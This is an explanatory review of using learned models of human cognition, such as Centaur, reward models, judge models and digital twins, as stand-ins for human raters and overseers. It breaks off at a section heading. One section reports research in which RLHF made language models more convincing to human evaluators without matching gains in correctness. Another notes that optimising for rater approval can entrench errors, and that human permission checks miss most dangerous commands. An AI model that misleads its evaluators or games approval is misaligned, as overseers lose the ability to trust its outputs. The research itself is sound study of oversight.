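# Using learned models of human cognition as stand-ins for human overseers and raters

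## What does it mean to let a model of human judgment stand in for a person?

Companies that build AI systems use human judgment to train and check them. Raters compare answers, testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and users approve or refuse actions an automated assistant proposes. People are slow at this work and expect to be paid, so developers have begun to ask whether a model could supply the judgments. Such a model is a stand-in because its output replaces a human rating, reaction or approval.

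Human judgment serves different purposes in rating, red-teaming and oversight. Raters' comparisons are used to train a reward model, which scores answers and guides the training of another model, so the raters' preferences shape the next system. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before the public does. The developer wants to see what an angry, gullible or merely persistent user types next, and whether the system copes. In oversight, a person reviews a piece of work, such as a code change or a command the system is about to run, and approves or stops it. That person can be held accountable for the decision later.

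Suppose someone in Europe asks a chatbot why summer is warmer than winter. Answer A is three tidy paragraphs that correctly explain the tilt of the Earth's axis but wrongly add that the Earth is closest to the Sun in July. Answer B is two blunt sentences, both true. Most raters don't know that the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July and don't look it up, and 73 in every 100 prefer A.

### From comparisons to a score

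The usual way to train on such preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. Next they collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Then the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

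Developers ask for comparisons because they are easy to give. Writing a good reply to every possible request is tedious, as Yu, Wan and colleagues point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), while saying which of two replies is more helpful or more truthful is much simpler. The optimiser needs a number for each answer, though, and raters supply only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects them:

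P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers answer A. If A leads by 1, the chance is 73%; a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The raters in the seasons example therefore put answer A one point ahead of answer B. Adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged because only the gap matters, so a reward of 4 means nothing without another reward to compare it with.

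The reward model learns these scores from the raters' choices. It is a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal representation of an answer into a single number. The loss for each choice in the data is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to that choice. When A scores one point higher than B, each rater who chose A adds 0.31 to the total loss and each rater who chose B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to make the total over all pairs as small as possible. For this pair alone, the total is smallest at a gap of 1, where the formula's prediction matches the raters' split. The false sentence about July lowers answer A's score only through the raters who notice it.

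The formula is an approximation that Lambert calls useful and says often works well, though Yu and colleagues warn that it may not match how people really choose. Because it gives each answer a single score, it can't represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish a pair that every rater is unsure about from one that two groups of raters firmly disagree about. Yu and colleagues survey alternatives, including one in which preference depends on regret, meaning how far a course of action falls short of the best one available. This alternative may predict real preferences better.

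### Why developers want to replace the raters

The plainest reason to use a model instead of a person is cost. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of the same label from a leading AI model at less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) report similar figures of about $1.30 per human example and about one cent per synthetic example, for which AI models both write and label the conversation. They estimated the human figure by dividing the crowdworker bill for an earlier red-teaming dataset, at least $60,000, by the number of examples.

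Banerjee and colleagues then trained three open models on the data each budget would buy. With synthetic data, most of the improvement in helpfulness came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data needed about $13,000 to become competitive, and even then it beat the best synthetic result on only two of the three models. On summarising, it never matched the synthetic data. A language model also decided which answers won, so the results depend on its judgment. The team checked it against two of their own members on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, although the check was small.

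Cheap labels can still be wrong in a consistent direction. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is the reverse. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove bias. The seasons example doesn't fit the rule, because the human raters there make the same mistake, and hiring more of them would only measure that mistake more precisely.

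Speed and repeatability matter most to researchers who study oversight itself. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested ways of helping people check AI-written sentences for factual errors. The baseline alone, in which people checked 1,918 sentences without help, took 475 participants. When the researchers later went back to the same pool, the raters had practised. Their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the kind of help that had worked best before no longer made a measurable difference. Nobody can rerun the experiment on those people as they were, whereas a model with fixed weights would be the same next month. But such a model would also have missed the practice effect, one of the study's more important findings.

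### Three kinds of stand-in

A reward model is the most familiar candidate. It is trained on many human choices and returns a score without reasons. For the seasons pair, it scores A higher because people usually choose answers like A.

A judge model is a language model with written instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions to act as an impartial judge, weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore length and the order of the answers, and finish with a verdict for one side or a tie. They don't include predicting what people would say. A strong judge model may well pick answer B, since any encyclopaedia gives the date of the Earth's closest approach to the Sun. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the swap as replacing the probability that a human prefers one answer with the probability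 that an AI does. Any bias or overconfidence in the judge then passes into the training target.

A cognitive model predicts how people behave in a task, including their mistakes and variability. The best-known candidate is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built by fine-tuning a language model on more than ten million choices from psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). If 73% of raters choose A over B, an ideal cognitive model of them would predict that 73% choose A, even if B is better.

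The reward model falls between the other two. Developers fit it to people's choices, as they would a cognitive model, but then use its score as though it measured quality.

### What raters would say and what is true

Social scientists distinguish descriptive accounts of how people act from normative accounts of how they should act. The descriptive prediction for answer A is that most raters will approve of it, while the normative verdict is that it contains an error. Both are correct, and a developer may need either one.

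For training, the verdict is usually more useful than a prediction of the rater's approval. Rewarding a model for predicted approval gives it no incentive to drop the line about July, and enough optimisation may lead it to produce more lines like it, a form of overoptimisation. For testing an oversight procedure, the judge model needs to miss the errors that people miss. One that always caught the July error would make the procedure look safe even though real raters would approve the answer.

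Human raters miss many errors. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters were right about 75.1% of the sentences. Majority votes raised that only to 80.6%, while an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people assess chatbot answers, suggests one reason. Evaluators tended to take dense text and a long list of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible, and they sometimes rewarded the same fluency and apparent completeness that made errors easy to miss.

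*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes correctness, which is how often an answer is right, from human approval, which is how often people consider it right. It also measures the human false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. In its experiments on a reading-comprehension task and a programming task, RLHF made models more convincing to human evaluators without a proportional gain in correctness. A cognitive model meant for oversight research should be able to predict that false positive rate, though a judge model doesn't need to.

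For some questions, what people would say and what is correct are nearly the same. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) observe in *ALTRA-TEST* that much rating work, such as judging the quality of a response, has no independent truth to check against, so human judgment defines the correct label. If the task is to say which of two letters of condolence is kinder, what people would say is most of what there is to know. Even then, someone has to choose which part of human judgment the stand-in should reproduce. Training normally needs one target per item, so it relies on the judgment that raters share. Other work needs their disagreements, which a stand-in that perfectly reproduced the majority view would omit.

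### Scoring a prediction of behaviour

The standard measure of a cognitive model is its negative log-likelihood, which is also the loss used to fit reward models. It is the average, over all responses in the data, of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's response. Lower values are better. If a model gave 90% to one observed choice and 40% to another, the two terms are 0.11 and 0.92, which average 0.51. Since exp(−0.51) is 0.60, the model's typical probability for what people did was 60%.

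Binz and colleagues report a score of 0.44 for Centaur on people whose data it had not seen, which corresponds to giving each actual response a probability of about 64%. Models that psychologists had built for particular tasks scored 0.56, or about 57%, and the language model underneath Centaur scored 0.58 before fine-tuning. The seven-point difference between Centaur and the older models compounds over many choices, so a record of a hundred choices would be more than 100,000 times as probable under Centaur. The measure heavily penalizes misplaced confidence, since a response to which the model gave 1% scores 4.6. The score also depends on how predictable people are. Where they split evenly between two options, even a perfect model scores 0.69, the same as a coin toss.

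A good score doesn't measure whether the predicted behaviour was wise. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A model that always predicted a 97% chance of approval, without reading the command, would be worthless as a guard, but its negative log-likelihood would be about 0.13, far better than Centaur's in the laboratory.

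Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission request had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and real users might do somewhat better because the testers had none of their own files at stake. Still, a faithful cognitive model of these testers would approve about 86% of the dangerous commands. Such a model would be useful for measuring how little protection the permission request gives, but it would be a very poor replacement for the request.

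Neither model would give consent, either, even if it accurately predicted that the owner of the files would click "approve". Consent requires someone with authority over the files to agree, which the owner does when she clicks, even absent-mindedly.

### Base models and post-trained models

Almost all these stand-ins start from a language model, and the model's stage of training matters. A base model has only been pretrained, which teaches it to continue text. Post-training, which includes RLHF among other methods, then turns it into an assistant or a reasoner. Lambert shows the difference with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large base model continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web pages. A post-trained model of the same size names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms, and stops.

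Post-training exerts a normative pull on a model, towards replies that raters approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how this affects predictions of human behaviour. They compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained counterpart, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. They correlated the probability each model gave to the options at each decision with what the players did. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

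The result reversed in simpler settings, where post-trained models won 57 to 14 on games played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. They also led in the first round of the bargaining, persuasion and negotiation games. Shapira and colleagues attribute the reversal to people's behaviour, which stays fairly close to the textbook solution in a single simple game. Over many rounds, people bluff, bear grudges and retaliate, which raters would seldom endorse in an assistant's reply.

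The mathematics of RLHF points the same way. In the standard version, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β sets how closely training holds the model to its starting point. With β at 1, a response that scores two points above another gains on it by a factor of about seven. Conduct that is common among people but unpopular with raters shrinks accordingly.

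The win counts only compare the two models in each pair, so the better one may still have done poorly. Every pair came from openly released models, so the strongest commercial systems remain untested. Base models are also awkward to use. Shapira and colleagues had to end each prompt with a half-finished data field for the model to complete. When they tried looser endings, the probability that base models assigned to the actual options fell from about 90% to under 10%.

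## How are models of human behaviour built, and how well do they predict people?

Binz and colleagues built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's openly released base model, to continue a psychology experiment the way a participant would. Later behavioural foundation models mostly vary this recipe by changing the data, model size or training method.

### Writing experiments out as text

Participants in a psychology experiment usually look at a screen and press keys, but a language model takes in text, so the team rewrote 160 experiments by hand in plain English, staying close to the original instructions. The dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each record covers one person's whole session, starting with the instructions and then listing in order everything the person saw, chose, and won or lost.

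In one recorded task, the participant chose between two lotteries. Lottery N offered an 80% chance of 4 points and otherwise nothing, while lottery U paid 3 points for certain. The participant pressed U. Lottery N was worth 3.2 points on average, so a model that always predicted the lottery with the higher average payoff would get this choice wrong. In other tasks, people pick slot machines, decide whether a letter matches the one they saw two steps earlier, forecast the weather from tarot cards, or find the odd one out among three objects.

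Binz and colleagues included only experiments that had public data on every choice and whose tasks still worked when converted to text. Most of the tasks involve learning and decision-making, which is quite different from judging a chatbot's answer. The participants come disproportionately from Western, educated and rich populations, and the records contain little information about who they were.

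Llama might also have been trained on these data during pretraining and memorised them. The team tested for this by checking whether the model became suspiciously certain as a passage went on, and found no sign of memorisation.

### Training on the choices alone

Adjusting all 70 billion weights of a model this size takes a great deal of computing power. The team instead froze the original weights, stored them in a compressed form, and added a small trainable correction, called a low-rank adapter, to each weight matrix in the network's main layers. With the adapter in place, a layer computes

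Y = XW + α · X L₁ L₂

where X is the layer's input, Y its output and W the frozen matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, L₁ and L₂, and α sets its strength. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows, so whatever the adapter contributes has to pass through eight numbers. That is what "rank 8" means. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million weights, while the two thin matrices together hold 128,000. Across the whole model the adapters add 0.15% to the number of weights, or roughly 100 million.

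The training loss counts only the participants' responses. In the lottery example, it depends on the probability Centaur gave to the participant's pressing U, not on whether Centaur predicted that lottery N would offer 4 points. Training therefore minimises the negative log-likelihood of human choices, which is also the measure used to score the model in testing. One pass through the data took about five days on a single high-end graphics processor. Longer training made the model overfit, meaning that it began to learn chance patterns in the training data.

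Three versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions, playing roles and reasoning predicted people's behaviour no better than the base model did.

### Predicting new participants

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and used it to predict the behaviour of the remaining 10%. Centaur's score of 0.44 comes from this test, as do the weaker scores of Llama and the psychologists' 14 specialised models. The specialised models included a version of prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities, and several models of how people learn from rewards. Centaur beat the specialised models in every experiment but one.

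The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Each specialised model used a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur has the participant's earlier choices in its prompt and can adjust to someone who avoids every gamble, for example. The team's own analysis suggests that having these earlier choices matters a lot. For two experiments, they could estimate the noise ceiling, the best prediction that the randomness in people's responses should allow. Centaur scored well above it, which they attribute to patterns across a person's successive choices that the standard estimate ignores. When they gave Centaur each problem separately, it did only about as well as the specialised models and reached roughly half the ceiling.

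A stand-in for a rater not previously observed would have to work in that second way. The headline score of 0.44 therefore probably overstates how well Centaur predicts strangers' isolated judgments, though two experiments are too few to say by how much.

### Letting the model make its own choices

In the tests so far, Centaur predicted one choice at a time and received the person's actual choice before predicting the next. In an open-loop simulation, it receives its own earlier choices instead, so small errors can build up until its choices no longer resemble a person's. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on three tasks.

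In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and must decide when to take the one that looks better and when to try the less familiar one to learn more. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points and people earned 52.8, a difference within the three-point margin the team had set for calling them equivalent. Centaur also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did, whereas many language models hardly explore it.

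In the two-step task, the player picks a spaceship, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. Some people repeat whatever choices earned treasure last time. Others keep track of which spaceship tends to reach which planet and plan accordingly. Centaur's simulated runs included both strategies and mixtures of the two, distributed much as they are among people. A model that had learned only the average participant's behaviour would have produced only one kind of run.

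The last task came from a study in which people predicted the moves of players in economic games. Some players were human, and others were artificial agents whose moves had matching statistics. Centaur predicted the humans' moves correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agents' moves 35% of the time. The team counts the lower figure in Centaur's favour, because people in the original study had also struggled to predict the artificial agents.

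Passing these tests is harder than predicting the next choice, and Centaur passed all three. However, the tests compare summary statistics and cover only a small fraction of the 160 experiments.

### New stories, options and subjects

Most tasks for a stand-in will be missing from its training data, so tests on out-of-distribution experiments are a better measure of its usefulness than tests on new participants. Binz and colleagues ran tests that were progressively further from the training data. The table gives the negative log-likelihoods and, in brackets, the typical probability each model assigned to people's actual responses.

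| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar experiments, new participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Third option added | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

The new cover story replaced the spaceships in the two-step task with magic carpets and changed little else. To test a third option, the team used Maggie's farm, an experiment that extends the horizon task. Psych-101 includes games with two options and games with more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur still predicted choices well, but the specialised model, with parameters fitted to the two-option game, did little better than guessing among three options, which would score 1.10.

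The logic questions were based on the entrance test for American law schools, and the team had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101. Fine-tuning still raised the typical probability from Llama's 15% to 19%, but both figures are low and the gain is small. The result isn't evidence that Centaur can predict how people reason in general.

Six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, were not in the training data. Centaur clearly beat Llama in five of them. In the sixth, which required long sequences of decisions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

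Centaur also predicted response times and brain activity, although it wasn't trained to predict either. People take longer to respond when their choice is more uncertain, so the team tested whether the spread of each model's predictions matched nearly four million response times. Statistical models that used Centaur's predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the specialised models'. In scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, Centaur's internal activity tracked their brain activity better than Llama's did. The improvement over Llama was tiny in scans of people reading sentences.

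The team also trained a smaller version, Minitaur, based on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It does well close to its training data but transfers less reliably to new experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) later found the same pattern in other small models. Critics of the large model report that it keeps much of its accuracy when they delete most of the task and leave only the person's past choices.

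Researchers can use Centaur to improve simpler models without settling that dispute. In an experiment from Psych-101, people chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was given the data and suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Written as a formula, this rule predicted people's choices better than the theories in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In these, people had sided with a more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. A formula that blended counting ratings with following the more reliable expert matched Centaur's fit on this task, and anyone can read and criticise that formula, whereas Centaur has 70 billion weights.

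### What post-training does to the fit

Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, is much larger, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Researchers contributed the experiments after a public call. The dataset includes more children, more countries and more kinds of task than Psych-101. One of the tasks, spotting phishing emails, is close to an overseer's work. Many of the records also describe the participant.

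In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it to compare base models with their post-trained versions from three openly released families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison. They measured each gap with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 counts as small. The average gap was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images.

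These differences are modest but growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations. A developer who replaces an old assistant with a new one can't assume the new one will imitate people better.

Overconfidence does not fully explain why post-trained models predict people's responses worse than base models do. An overconfident model can identify the most popular answer and still score badly. If 73% of raters prefer answer A and a model predicts A with 99% certainty, its negative log-likelihood is 1.25, while a perfect forecast of 73% would score 0.58. If overconfidence were the only problem, post-trained models would still pick out people's responses as often as base models do. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options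 and found that post-trained models were less accurate there too, so the models differed in which responses they rated most likely as well as in how confident they were.

The gap was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, the team suggests that base models have learned the shortcuts and biases of human writers, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, that training would make a model less useful as a simulated reviewer that needs to make human mistakes.

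This result partly conflicts with that of Shapira and colleagues, who found that post-trained models predicted people better than base models did in lotteries and one-off games. In Psych-201, post-training made predictions at least somewhat worse in every domain. The scoring may explain part of the disagreement, because Shapira and colleagues used correlations, which penalise overconfidence less than negative log-likelihood does. Another difference is that Psych-201's prompts include each participant's earlier responses.

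An older study found the opposite. In *CogBench* (2024), Coda-Forno, Binz and two colleagues put 35 language models, from the generations of GPT-3 and GPT-4, through seven classic psychology experiments and concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made models behave more like people. The two findings could both be right, because *CogBench* compared summary measures of the models' own behaviour, such as how much they explored, and an early base model that could barely follow a task would have scored poorly on those. The tiny gap in Qwen2 also fits the idea that early post-training did little damage. However, Binz and colleagues cite other research in which early models showed human-like biases that later, more heavily post-trained models lacked.

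Further training can also bring a model closer to human behaviour. On Psych-201 tasks that were absent from its training data, Centaur improved the fit to human responses by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The harm therefore seems to come from rewarding correct and helpful answers, as post-training usually does, and not from further training on what people did.

### Models that remember too much

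Even base models can be too good at predicting words to imitate people well. Oh and Linzen describe this problem in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*. People read a word faster when they expect it, so a good model of a reader should assign lower probability to the words that slow people down. Until about 2022, language models that predicted the next word better also matched human reading times better. With larger models, further gains in word prediction made the match worse.

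They attribute this to differences in memory between models and people. A large language model easily predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", while many readers have never heard the name or have forgotten it. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. The models also retain what they have read far better than people do, sometimes after only a handful of exposures.

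Language models and people differ just as much in short-term memory. A language model can access every earlier word in its prompt without decay, so it can predict the return of a minor character hundreds of pages into a Russian novel, when a person would have lost track. People also stumble over sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but language models predict only mild difficulty there.

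Oh and Linzen's paper is an opinion article, and some of its evidence is correlational, but the evidence also includes the finding that models trained on less text match reading times better. Their conclusion is compatible with the steady improvement of base models on Psych-201, because reading times and Psych-201 measure different things. Reading times reflect whether a particular word was surprising, while most of Psych-201 consists of deliberate responses, for which a better grasp of the instructions helps.

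In the seasons example, a model standing in for the raters has to predict that they will approve of an error the model could easily identify. Ordinary pretraining does not teach it which facts a typical rater lacks.

### Predicting a particular person

So far the aim has been to predict people in general, but some uses require more, such as a simulated panel whose members disagree as real raters do, or a model of one particular reviewer. The easiest approach is persona prompting, which means describing a person in the prompt and instructing the model to respond as them.

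Binz and colleagues tested personas on Psych-201 by placing a short interview before each record, covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where these were available. The effect on predictions was negligible, with d ranging from −0.02 to 0.02, even in experiments on child development, where age is known to affect behaviour. One reason may be that the records already contain the person's earlier choices, which are probably more informative about the next choice than age is. A persona could matter more where no such history exists.

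Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports for the Pew Research Center that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to present some opinions as nearly universal. Much of the disagreement in a panel of such respondents would therefore be between stereotypes of those groups.

A more ambitious approach is to build digital twins, which are models of specific people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. They then put the questions from 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to the sharing of misinformation, to both the people and their twins, and compared the two across 164 outcomes.

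Accuracy here is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person, and 0.746 for a persona with only 14 demographic facts. Giving the twins hundreds of extra answers from the person therefore raised accuracy by only 0.002 over the demographic persona.

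The twins' answers reflected differences between people somewhat better. Across participants, they correlated with the real answers at 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic personas and 0.08 without any personal information. Peng and colleagues illustrate how correlation can improve without a gain in accuracy. Suppose two people rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4. A demographic persona might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is one point off, but the twins' answers are in the right order. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, and the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

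The twins' errors were also systematic. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to answer perfectly. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did, and they gave lower ratings to creative ideas that came from humans. Any of these biases would distort a simulated rating panel. The twins also failed to reproduce some well-known effects of how choices are presented. People tend to stay with the default option, and the twins did so in a famous published experiment but not in a new one, probably because they had learned the published result from their training text. A developer who validated a stand-in only on textbook experiments would miss this failure.

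Peng and colleagues found that Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1 as the foundation for a twin, although it might seem better suited than a commercial assistant. They suggest the cause could be the older Llama model Centaur is built on, their prompt format or the unfamiliar tasks, but they didn't investigate further.

Part of the difficulty is that five hundred answers about a person's character are evidently little help in predicting how that person will respond to something new, whatever model is used. The team also trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome, using the same background data plus other participants' real answers to the same question. Even when trained on 650 participants, its correlation stayed below 0.29.

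Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) obtained better results with richer material in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to a long-running national survey. With demographic facts alone, it was right 60.4% of the time, about the same as predicting the most common answer for everyone. With the interview and other survey answers, it was right 72.8% of the time. People repeated their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the richer material closed nearly two thirds of the gap between the demographic predictions and people's own consistency. The simulations also agreed more with the individual than with a generic simulated respondent,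 unlike Peng and colleagues' twins.

The improvement didn't extend to behaviour with money at stake. In five economic games, the average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with the full material, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28. The simulated players' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most, and fine-tuning on other participants' data didn't correct this. The simulations also exaggerated the effects of experimental treatments, typically by a factor of 8.2 with demographic facts and 4.9 with the full material.

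The two studies used different language models, but the difference in their questions probably matters more. A two-hour interview about religion, work and politics reveals a lot about how someone will answer a survey on the same topics. Even after Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, the transcripts stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. Judging unfamiliar AI output is more like the new tasks on which the twins did poorly. Until someone tests this directly, a developer should assume that a simulated reviewer resembles a well-informed member of the public more than the specific person it simulates.

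### Other data and other kinds of model

Several groups have adapted Centaur's approach by changing the training data. Oh and Gobet describe Be.FM, which was also trained on the research literature on human behaviour, and Socrates, which was trained on large social science surveys that record who the respondents were. Socrates is therefore the more natural starting point for simulating a varied population of raters, while Centaur's strength is in modelling sequences of decisions by one person.

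Another group used reinforcement learning to train a model on risky choices. The model writes out its reasoning before it predicts, and is rewarded when the prediction matches what people chose. Ordinary reasoning models are trained by the same method but rewarded for correct answers. According to Oh and Gobet, the written reasoning contributed causally to the accuracy of the predictions. Readers can at least inspect this reasoning, whereas Centaur gives only probabilities.

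Decision models, a newer class, return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of generating text. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, compared ten of them with eight language models on a survey of household spending, several economic games and a field experiment in the labour market. The leading decision models reproduced the spread of human responses more closely in all three settings. Saxena and colleagues also report that these models were about ten times as fast as the fastest language model and could be over a hundred times cheaper.

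A direct forecast of how raters will split, such as 73% for answer A and 27% for answer B, is more useful for simulating them than a single verdict. But decision models were no better than language models at identifying the most common response in the spending survey, and they were worse in the games. A developer who needs the majority's choice would gain speed by using decision models but might lose accuracy.

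## What tests show that a model behaves like a person for the right reasons?

Two models could both predict that 73% of raters will prefer answer A in the seasons example. One might base this on which facts raters tend not to know, and the other only on the answer's length. If the developer then printed a fact-check beside each answer, many raters would turn against answer A, but the model that used only length would still predict 73%. Cognitive modellers have several ways of telling such models apart. A developer needs them because a stand-in will be used on items and instructions that differ from those in its training data.

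### Fit and the noise ceiling

If a model predicts people whose data it has not seen, it is not succeeding merely by memorising individuals. Centaur passes this test, and Oh and Gobet reproduced the result on 46 experiments. Their scores correlated at 0.994 with the published ones and were 0.024 worse on average. But the unseen participants did the same experiments as the people Centaur was trained on. If most people in an experiment tend to press the same key twice, a model that has learned only this habit will predict both groups well.

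A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score. Where raters split 73 to 27, a perfect forecast scores 0.58 and a coin toss scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.60 has therefore made about 85% of the possible improvement over guessing, even though its score is only 0.09 better than a coin toss. Further work on that model would improve its score very little.

Researchers can estimate the ceiling on prediction by giving the same problem to many people, or to one person repeatedly. This is expensive, and the estimate can be too low, as it was for Centaur in two experiments. Oh and Gobet suggest using the scores of fine-tuned models as the estimate instead. Their small models all reach nearly the same score on familiar experiments, which may mean that little predictable behaviour is left to capture. This estimate can also be too low, because a better model might still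 exceed it. Oh and Gobet trust it only for experiments like those in the training data, and they concede that the training method, rather than human randomness, may be limiting the models' scores.

### Running the model on its own

Predicting choices one at a time is an easy test to pass. A player might pull the left of two slot machines 50 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and pull the right one 50 times. A model that always gave a 99% chance to a repeat of the last choice would score about 0.06 on this record, where 0 is perfect. It would get only the switch badly wrong, but the switch is the only evidence in the record that the player learns from rewards. In an open-loop simulation, where the model is given its own past choices instead of the player's, it would change machines only at random, regardless of what they paid.

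*The importance of falsification in computational cognitive modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) argues that modellers should simulate a model and check whether it produces the effect that the experiment was designed to study. They should reject a model that doesn't, even if it fits the data well.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, put Centaur through this test on three tasks. In a reversal task, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swapped. The comparison data came from a simple learning model and not from people. After each trial, that model updates the value V of the machine it chose:

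V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and α, which the team set to 0.5, controls the speed of learning. A machine valued at 0.9 drops to 0.45 after one loss and to about 0.23 after two, so the simulated player soon tries the other machine. Centaur predicted these choices better than a post-trained Llama did. When Centaur made its own choices, however, it reversed its preference only weakly. In some of the 32 runs it stayed with the first machine to the end, and in others it wavered between the two as if at random. Llama reversed more convincingly. Because the data were artificial, the result doesn't measure how well Centaur predicts people on this task. But people do change machines within several trials of such a swap, so a run that never changes is unlike a person.

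The horizon task, which was in Centaur's training data, gave a similar result. People with six choices left try the less promising machine more often than people with only one, because they still have time to use what they learn. Centaur's simulated choices didn't show this effect, and they didn't improve over the six choices as people's did. This conflicts with Binz and colleagues' report that Centaur's scores and exploration on this task were human-like. Different measures may explain part of the conflict, because Namazova and colleagues looked at how often the better machine was chosen at each step, and total points can match even when the timing of exploration differs. But Binz and colleagues had also measured exploration directly, and nobody has reconciled the two findings.

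The last task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Centaur had not seen. Players match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and the rule changes without warning. A specialised model with four adjustable numbers, set to the same values for every student, predicted the choices of 75 students better than Centaur did. It also produced more realistic play. Centaur too often kept using a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and too often abandoned rules that were right.

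These failures matter more for stand-ins that receive their own earlier output, such as a simulated user who talks to a chatbot for twenty turns or a simulated reviewer who works through a long file and remembers earlier verdicts. They matter less for a model that rates unrelated pairs of answers, because it never receives its own earlier output.

### Changing the task

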